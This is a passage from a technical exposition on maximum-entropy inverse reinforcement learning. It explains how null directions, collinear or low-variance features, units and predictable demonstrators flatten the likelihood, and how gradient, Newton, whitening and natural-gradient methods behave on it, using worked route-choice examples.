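With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, every null direction has this form on the reachable states. If a weighted sum of features has the same total on every trajectory, then all continuations from a given state s must have the same remaining total, ψ(s). A step from s to s′ must therefore contribute ψ(s) − ψ(s′).

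When transitions are random, a step of potential shaping contributes ψ(s) minus the average of ψ over the possible next states. The total then varies with the random transitions, but no action changes the expected total, so the curvature is still zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a change that affects no reachable trajectory, such as a weight on ferries in a road network without ferries.

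Null directions therefore depend on the environment as well as on the list of features. If a ferry line opens, the ferry weight starts to affect drivers' behaviour. The weight on total progress also starts to affect it if drivers may end the trip wherever they like, because total progress then depends on where they stop.

The correlation between two features over single steps can understate or overstate the correlation between their totals over whole routes. Traffic lights and stop signs rarely stand at the same junction, so they are negatively correlated from step to step. But a route through the centre may have more of both than the ring road, in which case their counts rise together. The step correlation is too high if one feature is the climb in metres plus 0.1 if the road is paved, and another is the climb in metres plus 0.1 if the road is lit. The two are almost perfectly correlated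 from step to step because the climb varies far more than the 0.1 terms. Over a whole route, however, the climbs add up to the height of work above home, which is the same for every route. The totals therefore differ between routes only by a tenth of the number of paved steps and a tenth of the number of lit steps, and these may be unrelated.

### The 22 road features of the taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues described each taxi route by 22 counts. Seventeen are the miles driven in each category of road, with segments sorted by road type, by speed and by number of lanes. The other five are how many transitions between segments were straight, left, right, hard left and hard right.

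This description implies two exact dependences. If every segment has one road type, one speed class and one lane class, then the miles by road type, by speed class and by lane class each add up to the route's total miles. Adding 10 seconds per mile to the cost of every road type and subtracting the same amount from every speed class therefore changes no prediction, and the same holds for speed and lane classes. At most 20 of the 22 dimensions of the weight space affect the model's behaviour.

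There may be a third dependence. Ziebart and colleagues also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per edge, which penalises routes made of many short roads. If an edge is a road segment, and every move between segments counts as one of the five transition types, then a route with n segments has n − 1 transitions. Removing the cost per edge and adding 1.4 seconds to each type of transition would then lower every route's cost by 1.4 seconds and leave all the predictions unchanged.

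This affects how we can read the published costs, which include a cost in seconds per mile for each road type, with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour. The shift between road types and speed classes preserves the difference in cost between an interstate and a local road but not the ratio, so we cannot establish from trips alone that a mile of local road is twice as costly as a mile of interstate. We can use the trips to compare two roads if we specify the type, speed and lanes of both, because the shifts cancel in the total cost of a mile. The starting weights and the algorithm determine which of the equivalent weight vectors the fit produces. Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which they note has an effect similar to a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

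They also compared each demonstrated path only with a fixed class of reasonably good paths, to save time and to limit routes that go round in circles. The covariance is then computed over that class only. Any sum that is constant over all paths is still constant over the class, but other sums can become constant too. If the class for our commuter contained only the two short routes, f1 + f2 would equal −2 on both, and the correlation between distance and time, which is 0.98 over all four routes at θ = 0, would become −1.

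Geyer's analysis of a contingency table (a table of counts by category) shows the same effect. The full table has 128 cells and can in principle distinguish all 64 of the model's coefficients. After Geyer removed the 16 cells with an estimated mean of zero, one coefficient could no longer be estimated. In the taxi study, leaving out long detours presumably made total miles vary less between the candidate paths of a trip. That would flatten the likelihood along the direction that raises or lowers the cost of all miles together.

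### Features that nearly cancel and features that barely differ

Features are nearly collinear when such a dependence holds only approximately. *Collinearity* (2002), in the *Encyclopedia of Environmetrics*, explains that "collinearity" strictly refers to exact linear relationships but commonly also covers variables that are close to linearly related. In the four-route example, distance and time are nearly collinear at θ = 0 because their difference hardly varies.

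We can describe the same four routes with two features that are uncorrelated at all weights. The first is the average of distance and time, which is u, and the second is half their difference, which is εv. If their weights are θ1 + θ2 and θ1 − θ2, every route has the same reward as before. At θ = 0 the curvature matrix is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01, so the condition number is still 100. The flat direction now corresponds to a single feature that barely differs between routes, instead of two features that almost cancel.

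The choice of features affects which weights are uncertain. With distance and time as features, the data constrain the sum of the two weights well but not either weight by itself. With their average and difference as features, the data constrain the weight on the average well and the weight on the difference poorly, as the diagonal of the curvature matrix shows.

Some features barely vary between routes under any natural description. Suppose four routes pass 50, 50, 50 and 51 traffic lights. If all routes are equally likely, the variance of the count is 0.19. In a city where the routes pass 10, 30, 50 and 70 lights, the variance is 500. Villin and colleagues point out that a learner needs fewer demonstrations where the curvature is higher. At θ = 0, one trip in the second city gives about 2,700 times as much information about the weight on traffic lights as one trip in the first.

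The likelihood can also be nearly flat in a feature's weight because drivers rarely take the route where that feature differs, even if it differs sharply there. For example, if one route uses a ferry and the learned policy picks it once in 1,000 trips, the ferry count has a variance of about 0.001.

### Predictable behaviour

In ordinary linear regression, the covariance of the predictors depends only on the data, so collinear predictors are collinear whatever their coefficients. In maximum-entropy IRL, the feature covariance depends on the probability of each trajectory under the learned policy, which changes with the reward weights.

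Statisticians know this problem from generalised linear models, such as logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression gives an observation with predicted probability p a weight of p(1 − p) in the information matrix, so observations with nearly certain outcomes contribute little. Liao and Valliant (2025), in *Collinearity diagnostics in generalized linear models fitted with survey data*, review earlier work and find agreement that the problem comes from an ill-conditioned information matrix, not simply from collinear predictors. Lesaffre and Marx (1993) introduced the term "ML-collinearity" for collinearity among the weighted predictors at the maximum-likelihood estimate. According to the documentation of the statistics package SAS, the weights can reduce the effect of collinearity in the raw predictors, but they can also create an ill-conditioned matrix from predictors that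 are not collinear.

Both effects appear in the four-route example. The correlation between distance and time is

(Var(u) − ε² Var(v)) / (Var(u) + ε² Var(v)).

At θ = 0 both variances are 1, and the correlation is 0.98. As drivers dislike distance and time more, with equal weights on both, they take the short way more often and Var(u) shrinks. They stay undecided between the fast road and the street, so Var(v) remains 1.

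| Weights (distance, time) | Trips by the short way | Correlation | Eigenvalue for (1, 1) | Eigenvalue for (1, −1) | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 0.98 | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |
| −0.146, −0.547 (fitted) | 80% | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.01997 | 64 |
| −1.5, −1.5 | 99.75% | −0.007 | 0.0197 | 0.0200 | 1.01 |
| −2.5, −2.5 | 99.995% | −0.96 | 0.00036 | 0.0200 | 55 |

With weights of −1.5, the features are nearly uncorrelated and the condition number is close to 1, but both eigenvalues are only about 0.02. The direction (1, 1), which used to be steep, is now as flat as the other, and checking correlations or condition numbers would not reveal this. Weights of +1.5 give the same figures, with the long way in place of the short one. With weights of −2.5, the correlation is strongly negative and (1, 1) is the flattest direction, so the data constrain the difference between the two weights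 more tightly than their sum.

The curvature falls quickly as behaviour becomes more predictable. Once θ1 + θ2 is well away from zero, Var(u) is approximately 4 exp(−2|θ1 + θ2|), so each unit increase in |θ1 + θ2| divides the variance by e² ≈ 7.4. A cruder bound holds for any set of routes. If one route has probability p, and no two routes have feature counts more than D apart, the curvature in every direction is at most (1 − p)D². The likelihood surface is therefore nearly flat in every direction if the agent takes the same route 99% of the time and the feature counts are of moderate size.

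The weights can also steepen a direction only up to a limit. Mackinnon's *Collinearity in generalized linear models* bounds the collinearity in a generalised linear model in terms of that in the ordinary linear model. A similar argument works here. Let R be the largest factor by which the learned policy raises any trajectory's probability above its probability at θ = 0. Then the variance of v·f is at most R times its variance at θ = 0. With four routes, R cannot exceed 4, so a curvature of 0.02 at θ = 0 cannot exceed 0.08 at any other θ. With millions of routes, the limit is much looser. No similar bound stops the curvature from shrinking towards zero.

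Computing the curvature at both θ = 0 and the fitted weights separates two of the causes of flatness. If a direction is already flat at θ = 0, where all routes are equally likely, the routes differ little in that combination of features. If it is curved at θ = 0 but flat at the fitted weights, it is flat because the drivers' choices are predictable.

### Demonstrations with no finite estimate

Predictable drivers can also produce a data set for which the likelihood has no maximum, such as 100 trips that all go the short way. In Geyer's general test, a direction δ is a "direction of recession" if no available trajectory has a larger value of δ·f than the demonstrated average, δ·f̃. Moving along such a direction never lowers the likelihood. If every trajectory has the same value as the average, δ is a null direction and the likelihood is constant along it. If at least one trajectory has a smaller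 value, the likelihood keeps rising along δ and no finite weights maximise it.

In IRL with deterministic transitions, the maximum-entropy likelihood has no maximum at finite weights exactly when the demonstrator is flawless in the following sense: some weight vector makes every demonstrated trajectory optimal and at least one other trajectory worse. This is because the demonstrations' average reward under a weight vector can equal the largest possible reward only if every demonstration attains it.

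Weights can diverge even with real data, because the reward in the test does not have to be realistic. The training set in the taxi study contained roughly 1,850 trips by 25 drivers, and nobody would expect them all to be optimal for one realistic reward. But suppose no training trip had included a hard left turn, although some available path did. A reward that penalises only hard left turns would make every training trip optimal, and the weight on hard left turns would diverge to minus infinity.

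*Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011) gives a geometric condition for a maximum to exist. The feature counts of all the available trajectories are treated as points, and their convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains them. A maximum exists if and only if the demonstrated average lies in the hull's relative interior, meaning inside the hull and not on its edge. For the four routes, the hull is a thin rectangle about 2.83 long and 0.28 wide. If the average lies on one of the short ends, all trips went the same way round and no maximum exists. If ε were zero, the rectangle would collapse to a line segment, but an average between its end points would still be in the relative interior. Exact collinearity therefore makes the estimate ambiguous but does not prevent it from existing.

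On the edge of the hull, the log-likelihood approaches an upper bound without reaching it, unlike the objective for the fair coin, which increased without limit.

Infinite estimates can be common even when the true weights are moderate. If both features have weight −1.5, a driver takes the long way about once in 404 trips. With probability 0.78, a sample of 100 trips includes none in which the driver takes the long way, and θ1 + θ2 has no finite estimate from such a sample.

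Such a sample is still informative. Suppose all 100 trips went the short way and 52 of them used the fast road. In the limit, the long way has probability zero, and the two remaining routes give an estimate of 0.400 for θ1 − θ2, the same as before. For θ1 + θ2, Geyer recommends a one-sided confidence interval. Its upper end is the value at which 100 short trips in a row would have a probability of 5%. This requires a 97.05% chance of the short way on each trip, which corresponds to θ1 + θ2 = −1.75. The interval extends from there down to minus infinity, so the data show a strong preference for the short way but set no upper limit on its strength.

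According to *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families when the maximum likelihood estimator does not exist* (2018), most users who detect the problem switch to a smaller model for which an estimate seems to exist, even if that model fits badly or does not address their question.

Many users never detect that the likelihood has no maximum. A program that stops when the gradient falls below 0.000001 would stop near θ1 + θ2 = −7.3 and report ordinary-looking weights, although only the stopping rule determines that sum. The curvature there is about 0.000004, which users could mistake for a sign of collinearity. Geyer notes that a nearly singular Fisher information matrix can mean either that no maximum exists or that predictors are nearly collinear.

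A logistic regression from the same paper shows how the two differ. The predictor x runs from 1 to 30, and the outcome is 1 for x from 13 to 23 and 0 otherwise. A quadratic model keeps fitting these data better as its coefficients grow in the proportions −587, 72 and −2. The expression −587 + 72x − 2x² equals −11 at x = 12 and x = 24, and +11 at x = 13 and x = 23, so it is positive for every observation whose outcome is 1 and negative for the rest. Multiplying it by a larger number moves every predicted probability closer to the outcome. Liao and Valliant describe this kind of failure as complete separation, its usual name. R, the statistics program that Geyer used, issued a warning in this case but none for the contingency table, whose estimate was also infinite. Geyer's remedy is to search for directions of recession with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear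 constraints, instead of inspecting the curvature.

### Units

The eigenvalues of H also depend on the units of the features. Switching a feature from kilometres to metres multiplies its count by 1,000, divides its fitted weight by 1,000, and multiplies the curvature along that weight by a million. The switch does not change the predictions, the correlations between features, or whether a finite estimate exists.

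If we convert time in the four-route example from minutes to seconds, the condition number of the covariance matrix at θ = 0 rises from 100 to about 92,000. A good general remedy is to divide each count by its standard deviation under the learned policy, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. For two features with correlation ρ, the condition number is then (1 + |ρ|)/(1 − |ρ|), the smallest that any choice of units can give. In the example this is 100, which is the part of the problem due to collinearity.

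*singular information matrix in lrm.fit* (2008), a thread on an R mailing list, shows how easily poor scaling can be mistaken for collinearity. A user fitted a logistic regression with ten predictors, and the program stopped with an error about a singular information matrix. The user took this to mean that the predictors were collinear. A respondent pointed out that the predictor matrix had a condition number of over 557,000 and advised centring and scaling the variables.

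Only half of that advice carries over to IRL. Subtracting a constant from a feature count has no effect, because the covariance already removes the mean. But if routes have different numbers of steps, subtracting a constant from the feature at every step subtracts a multiple of the number of steps from the count, which creates a new feature that partly measures route length.

Replacing distance and time with u and v themselves would reduce the condition number at θ = 0 to 1. This would make optimisation easier, but it would add no information about how drivers trade distance against time. The weight on v is ε(θ1 − θ2), so recovering θ1 − θ2 requires dividing by ε = 0.1, which makes any error in that weight ten times as large.

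For a single feature, low variance and a large unit are algebraically equivalent, so we can distinguish them only by what we want to know. If we care about the effect of one more traffic light, we learn little about it from a city whose routes pass 50 or 51 lights, whatever unit we use.

### Correlation and flatness

People often put the problem in one sentence: correlated features make the likelihood flat. Each step of that argument needs a condition.

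Correlation between features is usually measured by pooling all the trips in the data. This also picks up differences between starting points, which add nothing to the curvature of the likelihood. For the drivers with weights of −1.5, distance and time have a correlation of −0.007 among the available routes. If half of these drivers live 10 units farther out in both distance and time, the correlation over all trips becomes 0.999.

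Suppose, then, that the correlation holds among the routes available for each trip, at the fitted weights. Some combination of the two features must then vary little compared with the features themselves, and in units that give both features the same variance the condition number must be high. The curvature may still be ample. If we multiply both distance and time by 10 by making all the roads ten times as long and slow, the correlation at θ = 0 is still 0.98, but the smaller eigenvalue rises from 0.02 to 2. That equals the larger eigenvalue of the original example. For two features with variances s1² and s2², the smaller eigenvalue lies between

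s1² s2² (1 − ρ²) / (s1² + s2²)

and twice that amount. A high correlation lowers it, and large differences between the routes raise it.

Weak correlations between features don't guarantee a well-curved likelihood either. In the example of drivers with weights of −1.5, the two features are uncorrelated, but the likelihood has two flat directions. With more than two features, there can even be an exact dependence when every pair is only weakly correlated. Suppose ten road categories divide up a total mileage that is the same on every route, and all ten counts have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations. Each correlation is then only −0.11, but raising all ten weights by the same amount doesn't change the learned policy. Checking the correlations pair by pair will miss this dependence, but computing the eigenvalues of the full correlation matrix will reveal it, because one of them is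 exactly zero.

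## Slow gradient ascent along flat directions

Gradient ascent starts from some set of weights, often all zero, and repeatedly takes a step uphill:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η∇L(θ(t)).

The user chooses a positive step size η. If η is small enough and a finite maximum exists, gradient ascent approaches it. However, progress along a flat direction can be so slow that the program stops far from the maximum.

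### How quickly the error shrinks

Near the maximum θ̂, L is approximately quadratic, and its gradient is −H(θ − θ̂). Write e for the error θ − θ̂. One step of ascent then gives

e(t+1) = (I − ηH) e(t),

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ.

All directions share the same step size η, and the steepest one limits it. If ηλ is greater than 2, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, so the error along that direction changes sign and grows at each step. The step size must therefore stay below 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The cautious choice η = 1/λmax removes the error along the steepest direction in one step. The error along the flattest direction is then multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step, where κ is the condition number, so halving it takes about 0.69κ steps if κ is large.

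For the four routes at θ = 0, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.02. With η = 0.5, the error along (1, 1) disappears in one step, but each step multiplies the error along (1, −1) by only 0.99. It takes 69 steps to halve that error and 459 to reduce it to 1%. The best fixed step size, 2/(2 + 0.02) = 0.99, only improves the factor to 0.98, which halves the error in 35 steps. Measuring time in seconds instead of minutes raises the condition number to about 92,000 and, with η = 1/λmax, the halving time to about 64,000 steps.

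Gradient ascent can also be slow when the condition number is low. At weights of −1.5 on both features, the two eigenvalues are almost equal, at about 0.02. A step size of 50 would suit that region, but the climb starts at θ = 0, where the curvature is 2 and the step size has to stay below 1. With η = 0.5, both errors shrink by only 1% per step near the maximum.

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) prove a convergence rate of this kind in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. A mean-field game models a large population in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole population. Their objective is again the logarithm of a partition function minus a linear term, so its matrix of second derivatives is a covariance. They show that each step multiplies the squared distance to the optimum by at most 1 − ηρ, where ρ is the smallest eigenvalue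 of this matrix over all points no farther from the optimum than the starting point. For the commuter of the earlier sections, with η = 0.5 and a start at zero, this bound guarantees an error of 1% after about 930 steps. This is roughly twice the local figure because the factor applies to the squared distance rather than the distance.

Their recommended step size is also conservative. They set it from an upper bound on the curvature that is at least 2√N times the largest possible eigenvalue of the covariance, where N is the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs, the steps are at least 20 times shorter than they need to be, so climbing along a flat direction takes correspondingly more of them.

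If all 100 trips go the short way, the likelihood has no maximum, and θ1 + θ2 falls roughly as −½ ln(4t), where t is the number of steps. Each doubling of the steps therefore lowers it by about 0.35. With η = 0.5, a program that stops once the gradient falls below 0.000001 runs for about half a million steps. On a flat direction with a finite maximum, the gradient instead shrinks by the same percentage at each step.

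### Stopping too early

Programs usually stop when the gradient is small or the likelihood barely improves. At a distance s from the maximum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the gradient is about λs, and the next step raises L by about ηλ²s² if ηλ is small. When λ is small, both quantities can be tiny while s is still large.

Suppose that 100 people out for a Sunday drive use the same four routes. Of these, 88 go the long way and 55 take the fast road, so ū = 0.76 and v̄ = 0.10. The average feature counts are 0.77 for distance and 0.75 for time. The formulas for the maximum give

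θ1 + θ2 = artanh(0.76) = 0.996 and θ1 − θ2 = artanh(0.10)/0.1 = 1.003,

so the weights at the maximum are 1.000 for distance and −0.004 for time. These drivers like distance and hardly care about time.

If the program uses η = 0.5 and stops when both predicted feature averages are within 0.025 of the demonstrated ones, it takes four steps from (0, 0) and none from (2, −1).

| | Distance weight | Time weight | Distance mismatch | Time mismatch | Predicted long way | Predicted fast road |
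|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.000 | −0.004 | 0 | 0 | 88.0% | 55.0% |
| Start at (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 87.2% | 50.2% |
| Start at (2, −1) | 2.000 | −1.000 | −0.021 | 0.018 | 88.1% | 64.6% |

The first run describes drivers who like extra time almost as much as extra distance, and the second describes drivers who dislike extra time. Both runs accurately predict the choice between the long and the short way. They predict the choice between the fast road and the street less accurately, but ε = 0.1 shrinks that error to a tenth of its size in the feature counts. If we match ū exactly, the test accepts every weight vector on the line segment from (−0.26, 1.25) to (2.33, −1.33).

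A plot of the likelihood would not show the problem, because the four steps from (0, 0) achieve 98.5% of the possible gain in L. Over all 100 trips, the data are 1.6 times as probable at the maximum as at the first stopping point, and 6.9 times as probable as at the second.

A stricter tolerance does help. Getting each weight within about 0.01 of its value at the maximum requires a tolerance of about 0.0002, which takes about 390 steps from (0, 0). If the curvature matrix H is available, ½gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient, is a better test because it estimates how much L can still rise. At the first stopping point, the estimate and the actual shortfall are both 0.0049. At the second, the estimate is 0.020 and the actual shortfall is 0.019. Running the program from several starting points is an easier check, and here it would reveal the problem immediately.

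Maximum-entropy models were common in natural language processing before they were used in IRL, and researchers there met the same difficulty. Malouf (2002), in *A comparison of algorithms for maximum entropy parameter estimation*, fitted such models to four language data sets and stopped every algorithm when the relative change in the log-likelihood fell below one ten-millionth. On a sentence-extraction task with about 198,000 features, the final divergence between model and data was 0.0025 for steepest ascent, about 44 times the 0.000056 reached by the best algorithm. Malouf concluded that the stopping test is sensitive to the speed of convergence. Steepest ascent still predicted new data with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the better-converged model. Malouf described all four data sets as badly ill-conditioned, with many different models having the same likelihood. Stopping early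 therefore did not harm the predictions, but the individual weights depended on the algorithm, which would have affected any interpretation of them.

### Null directions keep their starting values

Along a null direction v, the demonstrated and predicted averages of v·f are always equal, so the gradient has no component along v and gradient ascent never moves in that direction. Alkır and colleagues prove this for the two null directions of their problem, which come from adding a constant to all the multipliers of one group. They use this result to restrict their convergence proof to the remaining directions.

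In the commuter's fuel example, the null direction is (1, 1, −1). Gradient ascent from zero ends at weights of 0.085 for distance, −0.316 for time and −0.231 for fuel. Ascent from (1, 1, −1) ends at 1.085, 0.684 and −1.231, which predict exactly the same behaviour. The small positive weight on distance in the first result comes from the starting point. Of all the weights that fit equally well, those reached from zero have the smallest sum of squares. This makes them a convenient choice, but it isn't evidence that they describe the commuter's preferences.

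The Porto taxi data that Snoswell and colleagues used have three null directions, for the same reason as the road features in the 2008 taxi study. Their 14 features split the full length of a route in four separate ways, by number of lanes, road type, speed limit and toll. Their algorithm starts from zero, so the fitted weights in each of the four groups should add up to the same total, whatever the drivers prefer. The fit still took only about eight hours on a network of 292,604 road segments, so null directions need not prevent convergence.

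Gradient ascent moves slowly along a flat direction, so the starting weights affect the result for a while. In the four-route example, the difference between the weights is still half determined by its starting value after 69 steps. Starting from zero and stopping early therefore acts somewhat like a penalty on large weights, with a strength that depends on η and the number of steps.

### Errors in the predicted averages

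So far the program has computed Eθ[f] exactly, but in a large environment it may have to estimate it by averaging feature counts over simulated trips. With n trips per step, the random error in the gradient along an eigenvector has standard deviation √(λ/n), because λ is the variance of the feature counts in that direction. The true gradient at a distance s from the maximum is λs, which exceeds this standard deviation only if n > 1/(λs²).

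For the four routes near θ = 0, detecting an error of length 0.1 takes about 50 simulated trips in the steep direction and about 5,000 in the flat direction. A program that simulates fewer trips per step can still make progress because independent sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps, but a single small gradient is then poor evidence that the ascent has converged.

Systematic gradient errors do not cancel. Suppose an approximate planner always overestimates the average distance by 0.01 and underestimates the average time by 0.01. The weights at which the estimated gradient is zero then shift by about 0.5 each, in opposite directions. If the planner overestimates both averages by 0.01, each weight shifts by only about 0.005. In general, a constant gradient error b along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shifts the zero-gradient point by b/λ.

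Approximate feature expectations can also worsen the fit. In Snoswell and colleagues' comparison on FrozenLake, the log-likelihood of the 50 demonstrations was −133 with their exact calculation and −336 with the 2008 algorithm. This gap is much too large to come from a flat direction alone.

Some convergence guarantees for sampled gradients avoid the smallest eigenvalue by bounding something other than the error in the weights. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) proves that the expected number of samples needed to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal grows no faster than 1/ε² (here ε is the allowed error, not the 0.1 of the four routes). The bound grows as 1/ε⁴ for finding a policy within ε of the expert's in total variation, a measure of the difference in action probabilities. Neither guarantee limits the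 distance between the learned weights and the expert's, so weights far out along a flat direction can satisfy both.

### Rescaling and whitening the features

The remedies for slow ascent change the path to the maximum but not the likelihood, so none of them adds information about the weights.

Let A be an invertible matrix, and replace the features f by Af. Ordinary gradient ascent with the new features is equivalent to the following step in the original weights:

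θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η AᵀA ∇L(θ(t)).

The error now shrinks according to the eigenvalues of AHAᵀ instead of those of H. If A only rescales each feature, it can correct a bad choice of units, but the condition number of 100 caused by the collinearity of distance and time remains. Removing this collinearity requires whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated with variance 1.

At θ = 0, u and v are whitened versions of distance and time. For the Sunday drivers, gradient ascent with these features and a step size of 1 brings both θ1 + θ2 and θ1 − θ2 within 1% of their values at the maximum in seven steps, compared with about 460 for the original features. Whitening at θ = 0 helps less if the fitted drivers almost always take the short way, because the curvature for u is then tiny near the maximum and the last part of the ascent is slow again.

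Salakhutdinov, Roweis and Ghahramani (2003), in *On the Convergence of Bound Optimization Algorithms*, analysed generalised iterative scaling, an older way of fitting maximum-entropy models. It requires non-negative features. At each step, it compares the demonstrated average of a feature with the predicted one and adds the logarithm of their ratio, divided by s, to the weight. Here s is the largest total of all features on any single outcome. Near the maximum, the matrix that multiplies the error is

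I − (1/s) Cov(f) D⁻¹,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the average feature counts. Highly dependent features give a small eigenvalue of Cov(f) and so, in their words, "extremely slow convergence".

Large averages slow this algorithm too. For the four routes, we must add at least 1.1 to both feature counts to make them non-negative. At θ = 0, the algorithm then takes about 160 steps to halve the error along the flat direction. If we add 20 instead, it takes about 29,000. Neither shift would affect gradient ascent.

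Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested iterative scaling on logistic regression with 2,000 simulated feature vectors, whose values they had shifted by 20. It took over 2,500 iterations, and moving the features back towards zero made it almost twelve times as fast. With correlated features, moving them made it over four times as fast, and moving and whitening them made it twenty times as fast. Neither transformation changed the result. In principle the best whitening uses the covariance at the likelihood maximum, but this is unknown in advance, so they recommended using the covariance of the training data. In IRL that can be a poor substitute, because it includes the variation between trips with different starting points and destinations.

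### Newton and quasi-Newton steps

Newton's method recomputes the curvature at each step and divides it out:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + H⁻¹∇L(θ(t)).

A Newton step divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so errors along steep and flat directions shrink at similar rates. Three Newton steps from (0, 0) take the Sunday drivers' weights to 0.999 and −0.004, almost exactly the maximum.

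Newton steps can fail badly where the curvature is small. If the same climb starts at (1.25, 1.25), the model predicts the long way on 99.3% of trips, and the curvature along the sum of the weights is too low for the quadratic approximation to hold as far as the maximum. The first step changes θ1 + θ2 from 2.5 to −6.0, and the second changes it to about 75,000. Practical versions of the method therefore shorten a step that lowers the likelihood. If there is a null direction, H has no inverse, so programs usually use the pseudo-inverse instead, which leaves the null component unchanged. Rounding errors make a zero eigenvalue come out as a tiny number, so the program needs a cut-off below which it treats a direction as null. If the cut-off is too high, the weights also stay at their starting values along directions that are flat but not null.

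Dividing by a small eigenvalue, as a Newton step does, also amplifies errors in the gradient. With 100 simulated trips per step, the gradient noise along the flat direction has a standard deviation of 0.014. Noise of that size moves the weights by about 0.007 in a plain step with η = 0.5, but by about 0.7 in a Newton step.

The curvature matrix H has k² entries for k features, too many to store for a model with 198,000 features. Quasi-Newton methods estimate the effect of H⁻¹ from how the gradient changed over recent steps. The limited-memory version keeps only the last few steps, and Malouf says three to ten are enough in practice. Conjugate-gradient methods also use past steps, combining the current gradient with the previous direction to avoid searching the same directions repeatedly.

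In Malouf's timings on the sentence-extraction data, steepest ascent took 1,094 iterations and 190 seconds, while the limited-memory method took 63 iterations and 8.5 seconds. On a much larger task, dividing text into phrases, steepest ascent took about 24 hours and the limited-memory method about 40 minutes. Steepest ascent chose each step length by searching along the gradient, so a poorly tuned η does not explain the difference. With such a search, each new direction is nearly at right angles to the last, and the climb zigzags along the ridge.

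Snoswell and colleagues used a limited-memory method for IRL. The method builds its steps from gradients, so it also leaves the weight components along null directions at their starting values, unless limits on the weights change them.

### Natural gradients and a test in a grid world

A plain gradient step is the steepest way uphill for a given change in the weights, while the natural gradient is the steepest for a given change in behaviour. When the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change in behaviour, the natural gradient is F⁻¹∇L, where F is the Fisher information. For the maximum-entropy likelihood, F equals H, so the natural-gradient step with η = 1 is the Newton step. Under other losses, the two steps differ.

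In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) were the first to test natural gradients in IRL, a year before the paper by Ziebart and colleagues. They minimised a different loss, the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visited each state. To get the learner's policy, they computed the values of the actions under optimal behaviour and then gave higher-valued actions exponentially more probability. For the natural gradient, they measured changes in behaviour by the squared distance between policies and used a pseudo-inverse because many weights can produce the same policy.

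Neu and Szepesvári ran the test on a 10 × 10 grid in which each move succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five essentially random features, and the data were ten 100-step trajectories from an optimal policy. Each algorithm ran for 100 iterations with a hand-tuned learning rate. They then multiplied the features by a random matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features, but each new feature was a sum of all the old ones with positive weights. If the old features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the typical correlation between two new features would be about 0.75.

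| Algorithm | Mean error, original features | Mean error, transformed features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 | 0.0256 |
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 | 0 |
| RPROP | 0.0130 | 0.0110 |

RPROP keeps a separate step size for each weight, lengthening it while the slope keeps the same sign and shortening it when the sign changes. It can therefore take large steps even where the slope is small. The transformation hardly affected RPROP or natural gradients, but it slowed plain gradient descent, which still reached good solutions eventually.

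The figures are better evidence for the prediction about plain gradients than for a ranking of the methods. With the original features, plain gradients had the lowest mean error of the three. In theory, a linear transformation leaves the path of an idealised natural gradient unchanged, so the fall in its error from 0.0051 to 0 must come from something else, such as different starting points or random draws. The error measures only the mismatch between policies, so an algorithm can have a low error without recovering the true weights.

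Plain gradients also did best with few demonstrations, but natural gradients overtook them as the data increased. This may be because plain descent leaves the parameters near their starting values along poorly determined directions, while natural gradient descent quickly fits them to the sample, including its noise. Neu and Szepesvári did not test this explanation.

### Fisher information about a different set of parameters

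Later work also uses Fisher information to speed up IRL, but sometimes with a different matrix. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy with its own parameters, separate from those of the reward. An inner loop trains the policy for the current reward, and an outer loop changes the reward so that the trained policy gives the expert's actions a higher probability. The outer loop requires a hypergradient, which is the slope of the final fit with respect to the reward parameters, including the effect of changes in the trained policy.

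Computing the hypergradient requires the inverse of the Hessian of the inner training objective. Sevriukov and colleagues prove that this Hessian is proportional to the Fisher information about the policy parameters if the inner loop reaches its exact optimum and the policy can represent the behaviour the reward implies. A flat direction of this matrix is a change in the policy parameters, not the reward weights, that barely alters the actions.

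In the four-route example, let the policy have two parameters, a for the choice between the long and the short way and b for the choice between the fast road and the street, with E[u] = tanh a and E[v] = tanh b. At a = b = 0, the Fisher matrix for a and b is the identity, with a condition number of 1. But the reward weights determine these parameters through a = θ1 + θ2 and b = ε(θ1 − θ2), so by the chain rule the Fisher matrix for the reward weights again has eigenvalues 2 and 0.02. The method still takes a plain gradient step in the reward weights, so even a perfect hypergradient would shrink the error along the flat direction by only 1% per step with η = 0.5.

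The inner matrix can also be badly conditioned, so Sevriukov and colleagues add a multiple of the identity to it before solving. The updates become unstable if the multiple is too small and lose the curvature information if it is too large. On a grid from 0.001 to 100, the outer loss was lowest, at 185, with a multiple of 1, and highest, at 699, with 100. The loss varied erratically across the grid, with 206 at 0.01 but 428 at 0.1. They also replaced the full matrix with a compressed approximation, which saved memory on the larger of their two control tasks and, in some settings, also saved time.

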